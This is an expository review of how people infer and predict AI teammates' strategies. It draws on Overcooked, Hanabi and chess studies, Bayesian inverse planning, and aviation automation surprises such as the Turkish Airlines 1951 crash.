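# How people come to understand an AI teammate's strategy

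## The partners, the tasks and what it means to understand a strategy

An automated partner, or AI teammate, is a system that chooses its own actions in a task it shares with a person. Examples include flight-management computers, disaster-response robots, computer-controlled players in cooperative games and agents built on language models. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, give the usual conditions for calling humans and machines a team: the group contains at least one of each, their roles depend on each other, and people regard the machine as an independent entity with considerable freedom to make decisions. Because the roles depend on each other, the human has to plan around what the machine will do, which requires some idea of how it behaves.

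That idea can go wrong, as an example from Overcooked-AI, a research version of the video game *Overcooked*, shows. Two cooks, one human and one automated, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving point. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a moment when one soup is ready and another pot still lacks an onion. The human stands near the dishes and the finished soup, while the automated cook faces the unfinished pot. The best plan is for the human to add the onion and the automated cook to serve the soup, because the layout gives the human the advantage with onions and the automated cook the advantage with deliveries. The automated cook therefore leaves the pot and heads for a dish. But their positions suggest the opposite plan, and the human, who may well suppose that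 the automated cook will fill the pot, picks up a dish too.

There are now two dishes for one soup. Each cook can carry only one thing, so one of them has to put a dish down and go back for an onion. The pot needs 20 time steps of cooking once it is full, and every step of delay pushes back the next delivery, worth 20 points to the team. Carroll and colleagues use the scene to show a fault in the machine, which planned as if the human would play optimally. From the human's side, the scene also shows a sensible act being misread.

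The human in that kitchen might have wanted to know what the partner was doing (fetching a dish), why (it is better placed for deliveries) or what it would do next (collect the soup and serve it). *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) reports that airline pilots have had the same three questions about highly automated flight decks. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A player can see the automated cook walking towards the dishes without knowing why. A player who has noticed that it always fetches a dish when a soup finishes can predict the next trip, also without knowing the reason for it. And a player who knows that the machine is trying to deliver as many soups as possible knows why it acts, but cannot tell from that alone which of two finished soups it will take.

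The questions also arise at different times. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency, a real-time view of what a system is doing, from explainability, a retrospective account of the logic behind an action or recommendation. The committee thinks people under time pressure will rely mainly on the display, and that explanations will mostly help them by improving their understanding of the system for later use.

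### Policy, strategy and mental model

The automated cook has a policy, which is a written or learned rule that maps each situation to the cook's next action. Carroll and colleagues model the game as a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once all players have acted, and a single shared reward. In this model, a policy is a function π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

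Some policies are short enough to read. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a language model turn a decision tree for an Overcooked cook into code. The inputs include what each cook is holding, how many onions are in each pot and which job the teammate last completed. Under rules fixed in the instructions, a cook holding soup must deliver it, and a cook should not fetch a dish when no soup is ready. Carroll and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents whose policies are neural networks, which a user cannot read. Partners built on language models can have memory and, in the more advanced designs that Gao and colleagues describe, can also learn as they work. A user's understanding of such a partner's policy from last month may therefore be out of date.

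A strategy is coarser than a policy. It is the pattern of goals and division of labour behind a series of actions, such as "you bring the onions, I deliver". Many policies can carry out the same strategy, and a single action can fit several strategies. For example, a teammate who steps towards the dishes may be taking over all the deliveries or helping out just once.

The user forms a mental model of the partner, a working picture of how it behaves, and uses it to predict what the partner will do. This model need not resemble the partner's actual policy. For example, "It goes for whatever is nearest" may predict a large neural network's behavior very well. Partner and user can correct or fill in the picture through any channel that conveys intentions, including movement, text, speech, buttons and drawn plans. Using a channel takes mental effort and can draw the user's attention away from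 the task. Researchers use the term "workload" for the total demand of the task and the communication.

### Observability, predictability and directability

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two basic characteristics a machine needs before people can work with it as a teammate. Observability lets users see what automated agents are doing and will do next, and directability lets users redirect the agents smoothly when they see a need to step in.

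Klein, Woods and colleagues drew on the study of how people work together, particularly the linguist Herbert Clark's work on joint activity. In a duet, for example, each musician may make the same movements as a soloist but must also adjust to the other. *Ten Challenges* sets out four requirements for joint activity. The participants must agree, often tacitly, to work together, which the article calls the Basic Compact. They must be able to predict one another and to direct one another. They must also maintain common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share. The longer paper behind the article, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues' *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), argues that joint activity depends on mutual predictability. The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines and add others, such as negotiating goals and managing a teammate's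 attention.

The now familiar set of three comes from *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which aimed to give designers something they could build from. It defines observability as making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, observable to others. Observability also includes reading others' signals. *Ten Challenges* gives an aviation example of the harm that can follow when observability is missing. Automation can compensate for the uneven lift that ice on a wing produces without showing the crew that it is doing so. When it nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew has to take over an aircraft already in trouble.

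Predictability means that one's actions are regular enough for others to rely on them when planning their own. Johnson and colleagues knowingly combine two ideas here that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had distinguished. These are predictability, which is how well an action matches what someone who knows the goal expects, and legibility, which is how easily an onlooker can infer the goal from the action. *Ten Challenges* points out that a machine that adapts more to its user may become harder for that user to predict. Directability is the capacity to change what the other party does while the work is under way, whether through orders, role assignments, suggestions, or warnings that the speaker expects to change behaviour.

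All three were missing in a field study of a robot in the desert, which Johnson and colleagues cite. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, did not know why it had made certain decisions, and had no authority over the actions that only the robot could perform. Johnson and colleagues treat the second problem as one of predictability. Their scheme has no separate requirement for understanding why a robot acts as it does, so in effect it treats reasons as useful because they help people anticipate. They also say that too much information can do as much harm as too little, and that the designer's aim is to provide enough for the particular ways in which the two parties depend on each other.

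### The recurring test tasks

**Overcooked-AI** is the most common test environment for these questions. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a soup takes three onions and 20 time steps of cooking, and each delivery earns 20 points for both players. A cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever it is facing. If both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024), so both lose a turn when one wrongly guesses the other's path. The layouts pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the main one is avoiding collisions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, a long counter fills the middle of the kitchen, and the efficient but non-obvious plan is to pass onions across it instead of carrying them round. A player therefore needs to recognise that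 an onion their partner leaves on the counter is meant for them to take.

Scores can't be compared across studies, because researchers change the rules. In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a correct soup is worth 53 points, and an incorrect one still earns partial credit. The game is still used with language-model partners, as in the benchmark *CollabBench* (2026), where the human and the machine can also exchange messages.

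**Hanabi** is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see every hand except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. It uses up one of eight tokens, and discarding a card restores one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The team scores zero if it loses all three lives.

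Players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card they need, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal content. Someone told only "this card is red" may play it, reasoning that a teammate would hardly have mentioned it unless it were playable. A convention is a shared habit that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Machines that train together develop their own conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) tests language models on the same kind of inference, prompting them to state why a teammate gave a hint and how the receiver of their own hint will interpret it.

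In **team battle games**, or multiplayer online battle arenas (MOBAs), such as *Honor of Kings*, two teams fight on a large map. Each player controls one character, and the team that destroys the enemy base wins. Humans and agents on the same team have little time to talk, so *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023) gives them a common set of commands.

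**Hand-and-brain chess** splits one side's moves between two partners. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which knight to move and where. A strong brain can easily name a piece whose only good move a weak hand will not find. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) addresses this kind of mismatch in chess, aiming for a weaker player to be able to take over from the stronger one at any point.

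**Simulated search missions** send a person and one or more robots or software agents through a building, a disaster area or unexplored ground to find victims or other targets. The person and the machines usually see different parts of the scene, so they depend on each other's reports. In the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a related contest that Johnson and colleagues describe, twenty-six teams from eight countries steered simulated disaster-response robots through three tasks.

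### Measuring understanding

The most direct test is a prediction quiz. The experimenter stops the game or shows a recorded scene, asks what the partner will do next, and compares the answer with what the policy does. A situation-awareness probe is broader. The task freezes, the screen goes blank, and the participant answers questions at three levels: what is present (what is the partner holding?), what it means (is the partner serving or refilling?) and what will happen next (where will the partner be in five seconds?). A participant can do well on such a probe by watching the pots while understanding little about the partner.

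Most game studies report team score. Carroll and colleagues use the total reward over 400 time steps as a proxy for coordination, which is reasonable in a kitchen game where the cooks cannot do well without cooperating. In other games, a strong partner can earn a high team score even when the human is confused. Carroll and colleagues suspect this happened with human-AI teams in the battle game *Dota*, where the advantage may have come from the AI's individual skill. A partner's speed alone can have this effect, so *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) changed Overcooked-AI to make both cooks move simultaneously. The choice of baseline also matters. Gao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which human-AI combinations did not, on average, outperform the better of the human and the AI working alone.

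The standard measure of workload is the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on which participants rate mental, physical and time demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. It helps researchers check whether making a partner clearer also exhausts its user. The National Academies' committee found mixed evidence on whether transparency increases workload. One study reported higher workload when a display showed the system's uncertainty, but several others found no increase as transparency rose.

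Researchers usually measure trust and satisfaction with rating scales. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), an experiment on explainable AI (XAI), participants played four 80-second sessions of Overcooked-AI with written, spoken or no explanations. They then rated how fluent the teamwork was, and how likeable, intelligent, safe, lifelike and human-like the agent seemed. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) asked players, among other things, whether they would like to work with the same AI again. These ratings are useful, but a player can give them without being able to say what the AI will do next. A stricter, behavioural measure of trust counts how often people accept a system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice.

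Measures of performance, understanding and users' feelings sometimes agree. In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008), a software stand-in for a robot commented on users' plans before the robot carried them out. Performance improved, users' mental models of the robot's capabilities became more accurate, and users felt more effective and had a stronger sense of collaborating. Because the study measured these separately, it could show that users' feelings had some basis.

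An automated cook might have a policy of taking whichever open job is the shortest walk away. It usually stands beside the onions, so in 90 of the 100 decisions it makes during a session, the nearest job is to fetch an onion. The user concludes that it fills the pots and leaves the serving to humans. This explanation correctly predicts those 90 decisions, and the user rates the statement "I understood my partner" six out of seven. In the other ten decisions, a soup is ready and the automated cook happens to be closer to the dishes. Both go to serve, and the busy user attributes the duplicated dish to bad luck.

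This user would score 90 per cent on a quiz that sampled the session at random, but zero on one that used only those ten moments, when the user most needs to know what the partner will do. Suppose the designers add a caption, "Helping with the soup", every time the cook moves. The caption is true of both jobs, so it cannot improve the user's predictions, but the rating may well go up. The National Academies' committee cites studies in which explanations increased trust even though they contained no substantive new information.

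## How people infer an automated partner's intentions, and how the inference fails

The user who decided that the automated cook fills the pots and leaves the serving to humans had inferred a goal from a run of actions. Cognitive scientists model this kind of inference with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In the notation of *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023):

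P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing the action. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the partner had that goal. The observer estimates it by imagining how the partner would plan. The better an action serves a goal, the more likely a partner with that goal is to take it. The sign ∝ means that the observer still has to scale the results to add up to one. Researchers call this calculation inverse planning because it reasons from actions back to a goal, the reverse of planning.

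### A worked example

Suppose the automated cook stands in a narrow passage with the onions at the left end and the dishes at the right. One soup is ready, and another pot needs one more onion. Because the cook has mostly fetched onions so far, the user thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its goal is to fill the pot and a 20 per cent chance that its goal is to serve the soup.

The likelihoods depend on how closely the cook keeps to the best route. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a model of how people draw social conclusions from verbal descriptions, uses a common rule for this, which in terms of costs reads:

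P(a | g) = exp(−β C(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β C(a′, g))

Here C(a, g) is the number of steps the cook needs to reach goal g if it starts with action a, and the sum runs over all the actions available to it. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the cook prefers short routes. When β is zero, the cook moves at random, and when β is high, it almost always takes the shortest route. In the passage, a step in the wrong direction adds two steps, one out and one back. With β = 1, the cook steps right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, if it is going to serve, and with probability of about 0.12 if it is going to fill the pot.

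The cook steps right. The user multiplies 0.8 by 0.12 to get 0.096 for filling, and 0.2 by 0.88 to get 0.176 for serving. The user then scales these results to add up to one, which gives 0.35 and 0.65, and uses them as the priors for the next step.

| What the user has seen | Filling the pot | Serving the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 20% |
| One step right | 35% | 65% |
| Two steps right | 7% | 93% |
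| Three steps right | 1% | 99% |

A user who thinks the cook is clumsy will learn less from the same steps. With β = 0.25, three steps right bring serving to only 53 per cent. And a busy user may have to act after the first step, when even the more trusting calculation leaves one chance in three of being wrong. (Designers can choose movements that separate the goals sooner, which is the idea behind legible motion.)

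People's judgements often match the model's. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) tested both on a puzzle in which an agent collects keys on its way to a gem. People and the model agreed that the agent still wanted the red gem when it was just above a green key, a position that left its goal in doubt because it might seem to be collecting both keys. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people also recognise goals in actions that fail, which lets them help someone who is about to make a mistake.

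A full calculation of a partner's intentions has to weigh every plan that could lead to each goal, and people are unlikely to do this. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) describes it as almost impossible for a person in a complex situation, and proposes that observers lean towards predictable plans instead.

### Where the inference breaks

**The true goal is missing from the list.** Perhaps the cook stepped right to clear the passage so that the human could reach the onions. The three steps are exactly as likely under that goal as under serving. A user who has never thought of it has in effect given it a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, and ends up 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer. If the user had given it a prior of one in ten, the probabilities after the same steps would have been 64 per cent for serving and 35 per cent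 for clearing the way. The user still wouldn't know which goal was true, but would have reason to be careful.

**The partner is in a hidden mode.** A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same situation or input. A cook in a tidying mode might carry dishes away whether or not a soup is ready, and a user who doesn't know about the mode will work out the likelihoods from the wrong policy. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the fatal 1990 crash at Bangalore. When the pilot selected a lower altitude, the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, so the selection also switched it into a mode called "open descent", which idled the engines and ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

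**The partner reacts to data the user cannot see.** It acts on its sensor data and memory, which may differ from what the user sees. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) therefore infers an agent's goal and beliefs together. If the cook's camera registers a half-full pot as full, going for a dish is a sensible move. But to a user who can see that the pot is half full, several combinations of goal and belief explain the trip equally well. The cook may be trying to serve and have misread the pot, or it may have read the pot correctly and be tidying up.

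**The partner keeps changing its goal.** A cook that picks the nearest job afresh at every time step may keep switching between right and left as the pots and the human change. The user's estimate that it is going to serve rises to 65 per cent with each step right and falls back to 20 with each step left, so watching for longer does not help. The full inverse-planning model in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* has observers assume that others choose a plan in advance and then carry it out, which describes this cook poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm instead assumes that the agent plans a little way ahead and then replans, and it can recover goals from paths with failures and backtracking. However, its task is easier than this user's if the agent keeps the same goal each time it replans.

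### What pilots reported about their automation

Aviation has the longest record of such failures, because from the 1980s airline pilots worked with flight computers that could change the aircraft's speed, height and direction without a new command. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. "Glass cockpit" refers to the computer screens that had replaced most of the dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. About 55 per cent of pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that it still surprised them, and about 20 per cent said there were modes and features they did not understand. The pilots' three questions about automation, mentioned earlier, come from Wiener's summary of these results.

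To find out the reasons for such ratings, Sarter and Woods asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe surprises they had experienced. They sent 887 questionnaires and got 135 back, so pilots with surprises to report may be over-represented, but their accounts are still informative. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For instance, if the aircraft was climbing or descending too steeply to keep a safe speed, the system dropped the vertical speed the pilot had selected and switched to another mode, which could change the rate of climb or descent dramatically.

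In another incident, air traffic control had held a crew at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew could see where they were, but they had forgotten to change the figure in the computer, which was still working from 31,000. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent starting, the aircraft did not descend. By the time they had worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

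Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Most handled the routine tasks well. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must switch it off. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for. Only five of the 20 could predict both of the mode indications that matter most during the take-off roll.

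When the experimenters later cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the indication had disappeared. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The results show that experienced pilots could fly the aircraft routinely for years with gaps in their mental models, because ordinary flights seldom exposed those gaps. The experimenters had built the flight around known trouble spots, so the study's figures do not measure how often such errors occur in service.

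Sarter and Woods use the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. When that awareness fails, the crew can experience an automation surprise, in which the system does something they didn't expect or fails to do something they did. According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide: the system acts without having just been instructed to, the users' mental models have gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually detect the misunderstanding from the aircraft's movements and not from the displays. They may notice it, for example, when the aircraft flies through an altitude where it should have levelled off, which leaves less time to correct it. *Team play with a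 powerful and independent agent* still found mode errors and automation surprises in a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, a newer aircraft and one of the most automated airliners of its day.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), describes how an error in one instrument led the autothrottle to do something the crew did not recognise.

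The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autothrottle normally used the left one. The first officer was flying with the right-hand autopilot on, and that autopilot used the right one. During the approach the left altimeter read −8 feet, but the system did not register a fault, so the autothrottle did not switch to the other altimeter. The crew had some signs of a problem: the reading was visible on the captain's display, landing-gear warnings sounded several times on the way down, and a third pilot, who was observing, mentioned the altimeter error to the captain. But the flight manuals contained no procedure for the fault, and the pilots' training would not have taught them what it meant for the autothrottle.

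The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare" that closes the throttles just before touchdown. It comes on when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended far enough, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. As the aircraft began to follow the glide path, the ideal line of descent to the runway, the autothrottle was receiving a radio height of −8 feet, although the aircraft was nowhere near the ground. The other conditions were also met, so the autothrottle reduced both engines to idle, and the word RETARD appeared on the pilots' displays.

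The crew happened to expect idle engines. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide path, so it had to slow down and descend to join it. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that this masked the change of mode. In terms of Bayes' rule, idle engines were about equally likely whether the autothrottle was managing the speed normally or had gone into its landing mode, so they gave the crew no reason to revise their view. The difference would show only when the aircraft reached the chosen speed of 144 knots and thrust should have increased again.

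They did not, and the speed fell below 144 knots at a height of 750 feet. The autopilot, which had the correct height, kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose, which slowed it further. The crew were still working through the landing checklist. The airline's rules required them to finish it by 1,000 feet or break off the approach. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. Nobody reacted until the control columns shook at 460 feet to warn of an approaching stall, in which the wings no longer provide enough lift.

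The first officer at once pushed the throttles forward. The captain took control, which probably interrupted the movement, and the autothrottle, still on, pulled the levers back to idle. Sarter and Woods had found the same gap in knowledge on the simulated runway, though there the levers moved the other way. The captain then disconnected the autothrottle but did not immediately add power. Full thrust came nine seconds after the warning, but the aircraft had already stalled about 350 feet above the ground.

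The Board traced the loss of speed to the altimeter and autothrottle, but it also faulted the crew for not monitoring the airspeed and not carrying out the stall recovery correctly. A pilot who watched the airspeed could have saved the flight without knowing what the autothrottle was doing. Boeing had discussed two cases in 2004 in which the landing mode came on at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and had decided that the existing warnings gave pilots enough time to intervene.

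### Whether poor feedback is the fault

Twenty years before that crash, *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) had attributed accidents like it to automation giving the crew too little information, rather than to aircraft having too much automation. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could do no more. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. Norman argues that a first officer flying by hand would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the cause.

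Norman also describes a case without automation, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied to anyone, so his silence was little evidence that something was wrong. Norman uses the case to show that a human partner who gives no feedback can cause the same trouble as a machine.

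The Amsterdam accident partly supports this argument but also complicates it, because the displays showed RETARD and so the crew did have feedback in the narrow sense. Norman anticipates this problem with the example of a 747 whose control wheel turned in plain view without anyone noticing. Feedback has to attract attention and tell users something they would not see if the automation were behaving as expected. A colleague who said "I'm closing the throttles because we're about to touch down" would have alarmed everyone in the cockpit. But Norman admits that designers do not yet know how to make machines comment this naturally, and warns that adding alarms, each triggered by a single threshold, causes other problems.

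Feedback is also not enough if users don't know what it means. According to Sarter and Woods, poor feedback keeps pilots from discovering the errors in their mental models, and those errors make the displays harder to interpret. The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 in 2013 had a similar mix of causes. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, listed the crew's mismanaged descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed, and the flying pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control among the causes. It named the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, and Boeing's inadequate description of them, as contributing factors.

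### Reading intentions into a machine

When the displays are unclear, people often fall back on what they know about other people. Woods and Sarter quote a joke definition of a software agent as a program with an interface so obscure that the user must think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of thinking the intentional stance, in which one predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One can instead predict from what the thing was built to do (the design stance) or from physical laws, as with a falling object (the physical stance).

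People apply the intentional stance less readily to machines than to humans. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* reviews a brain-imaging study in which areas associated with thinking about other minds became active for human partners but not for artificial ones. It also covers a study in which people ascribed intentions significantly more often to humans than to robots or computers. Individuals also differ. *Too good to be true* (2024) cites work in which people whose jobs demand a lot of thinking about minds, such as psychotherapists, attributed intentions to robots more often than roboticists did. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* measures whether people take this stance by showing them 34 short picture stories about a robot called iCub and asking them to place the cause of its behaviour on a scale from mechanical, such as a calibration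 problem, to mental.

The case for the intentional stance is mainly practical. Nobody can predict a complex agent from the physics of its parts, and *The Intentional Stance Test-2* describes assuming that the agent has mental states as the more efficient strategy. It also cites studies in which people who attributed mental states to robots trusted and accepted them more. The worked example requires only that the cook pursue its goal efficiently, as engineers build many machines to do. A user who thinks "it wants to serve the soup" will predict the cook's next few steps correctly whether or not the cook wants anything.

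*Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020) acknowledges the appeal of applying a general theory of human mindreading to robots, including the argument that designers make robots rational on purpose, but concludes that doing so is a mistake. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* notes that people are good at judging other people's intentions, but that this skill need not extend to robots. One danger is that people who attribute goals to a robot will also attribute human motives to it. *Too good to be true* reports that people refused free gifts from robots because they inferred bad intentions, and it calls the hidden drawbacks they imagined "phantom costs". An automated cook that takes the last dish might likewise seem greedy to its partner.

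Users may also expect a machine to keep learning, as a human would. A human cook who has bumped into a partner twice at the dish rack will probably try another route the third time. An automated cook with a fixed policy will take the same route whenever the situation repeats, so a user who waits for it to learn will keep colliding with it.

The studies on attribution mostly cannot settle this dispute, because a rating on a scale, higher trust or activity in a brain area does not show whether the person could have predicted the robot's next move. The kitchen and cockpit cases suggest that attributing a goal to a machine helps as long as the machine is pursuing that goal and has the same information as the user. "It is trying to hold 144 knots" is an intentional reading of an autothrottle, and a good one for most of an approach. In retard flare it is false, and it is more useful to know how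 the system is designed to behave in this mode, which is to close the throttles and stop holding the selected speed.

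## When the partner plays above the user's level

A crew that knew about retard flare could have predicted what the autothrottle would do, because the rule behind it is simple. A partner that plans better than its user is harder to predict, even if the user knows its goal and sees all the same data. Inverse planning requires the user to imagine how the partner would pursue that goal. Someone who can look only two moves ahead cannot picture a ten-move plan, and may mistake a very good move for a blunder.

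### Moves that need the right follow-up

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes such a move by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, which it could have reached in one move. A grandmaster who saw the position moved the bishop straight to e3. In one critical continuation, the reason for the detour appears four moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade chess players learn to avoid. With the black pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

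A weaker player who took over after the bishop's retreat would probably never consider the sacrifice, and would miss one of the main reasons for the detour. Similarly, chess players who copy an engine's recommended moves often cannot follow them up, as *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* notes.

An example with invented figures shows how this changes which move is best. Suppose a strong partner must choose between a sharp move and a plain one, and a coin toss will then decide whether the partner or the user makes the team's next move. The partner always finds the right next move. After the sharp move, the user finds it one time in five, and the team's chance of winning is 90 per cent if the next move is right and 30 per cent if it is wrong. After the plain move, the user finds it four times in five, and the chances are 75 and 60 per cent.

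| | If the partner moves next | If the user moves next | Before the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp move | 90% | 42% | 66% |
| Plain move | 75% | 72% | 73.5% |

An engine built for ordinary chess chooses moves as if it will also make its side's next move, so it plays a sharp move when a simpler one would work better for it and its human partner.

Explaining the sharp move may not help either. Computer scientists believe that evaluating positions in games of this kind is, in general, outside NP, the class of problems whose answers have short, quickly checked proofs. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* concludes that some good moves may have no succinct explanation. It therefore proposes a practical test, in which a move counts as interpretable to a weaker player if that player can find an effective way to continue.

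### Conventions learned with other machines

A strong partner's signals can be as hard to understand as its moves. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores for Hanabi agents, out of a maximum of 25. A learned agent, SAD, averaged 24.0 when it played with a copy of itself and 3.0 with agents it had not met in training. Another, ACHA, fell from 22.7 to 1.0. The test conditions varied between papers, but that is unlikely to explain drops this large. Both agents had learned to play very well, but only with copies of themselves that could understand their hints.

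Other-Play is a training method meant to prevent this by discouraging conventions that rest on an arbitrary choice, such as which colour stands for which instruction. Agents trained with it averaged 22.5 points with unfamiliar machine partners. But the method assumes that the partner has also prepared to play with strangers, whereas human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards. Some Other-Play agents still develop private signals, such as using a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card".

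Siu and colleagues expected people to prefer Other-Play and to score higher with it than with SmartBot, the best of the agents that follow hand-written rules. Twenty-nine adults played a practice game and then three games with each agent. The experimenters varied the order of the agents and did not tell the players which one they were playing with. After every game, the players rated 12 statements on a seven-point scale, including "I understand the agent's intentions". At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

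Neither expectation held. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though a larger study might find a difference. In the direct comparison, players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it more and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable and the better Hanabi player. They rated the two agents about the same only on mental workload, and their comments suggest that this was because some had given up on working with Other-Play and so found it undemanding. After Other-Play had ignored several hints, one player said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

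Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

The 19 players who called themselves experts rated Other-Play lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, but the two groups did not differ significantly on SmartBot. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on their knowledge of familiar situations, and that much of it is useless with a partner whose habits are unfamiliar. They also point out that experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot games (r = 0.25) but not in Other-Play games (r = 0.19). Those correlations are too similar to add much support for this explanation.

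The players only rated how well they understood each agent, so the experiment cannot show whether they could predict SmartBot's moves any better. It also used only one agent of each type, so it could not separate the effect of learning from the particular habits of Other-Play. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that partly separated the two. In it, 241 people played four games with each of two agents drawn from a pool of eight.

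This time SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues describe the result as largely in line with their earlier one, but the earlier players had clearly preferred SmartBot, so the new result weakens that finding. The mix of players may explain the difference. Most of the original 29 were experienced, and the novices among them rated the two agents about equally.

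Some of the highest ratings went to learned agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, which shows that people do not object to learned partners as such. At the method's first level, an agent uses no conventions and acts only on what the cards and hints literally establish. At each later level, the agent assumes that its partner plays at the level below. Any convention that emerges therefore has a chain of reasoning behind it, which may make it easier for a newcomer to work out.

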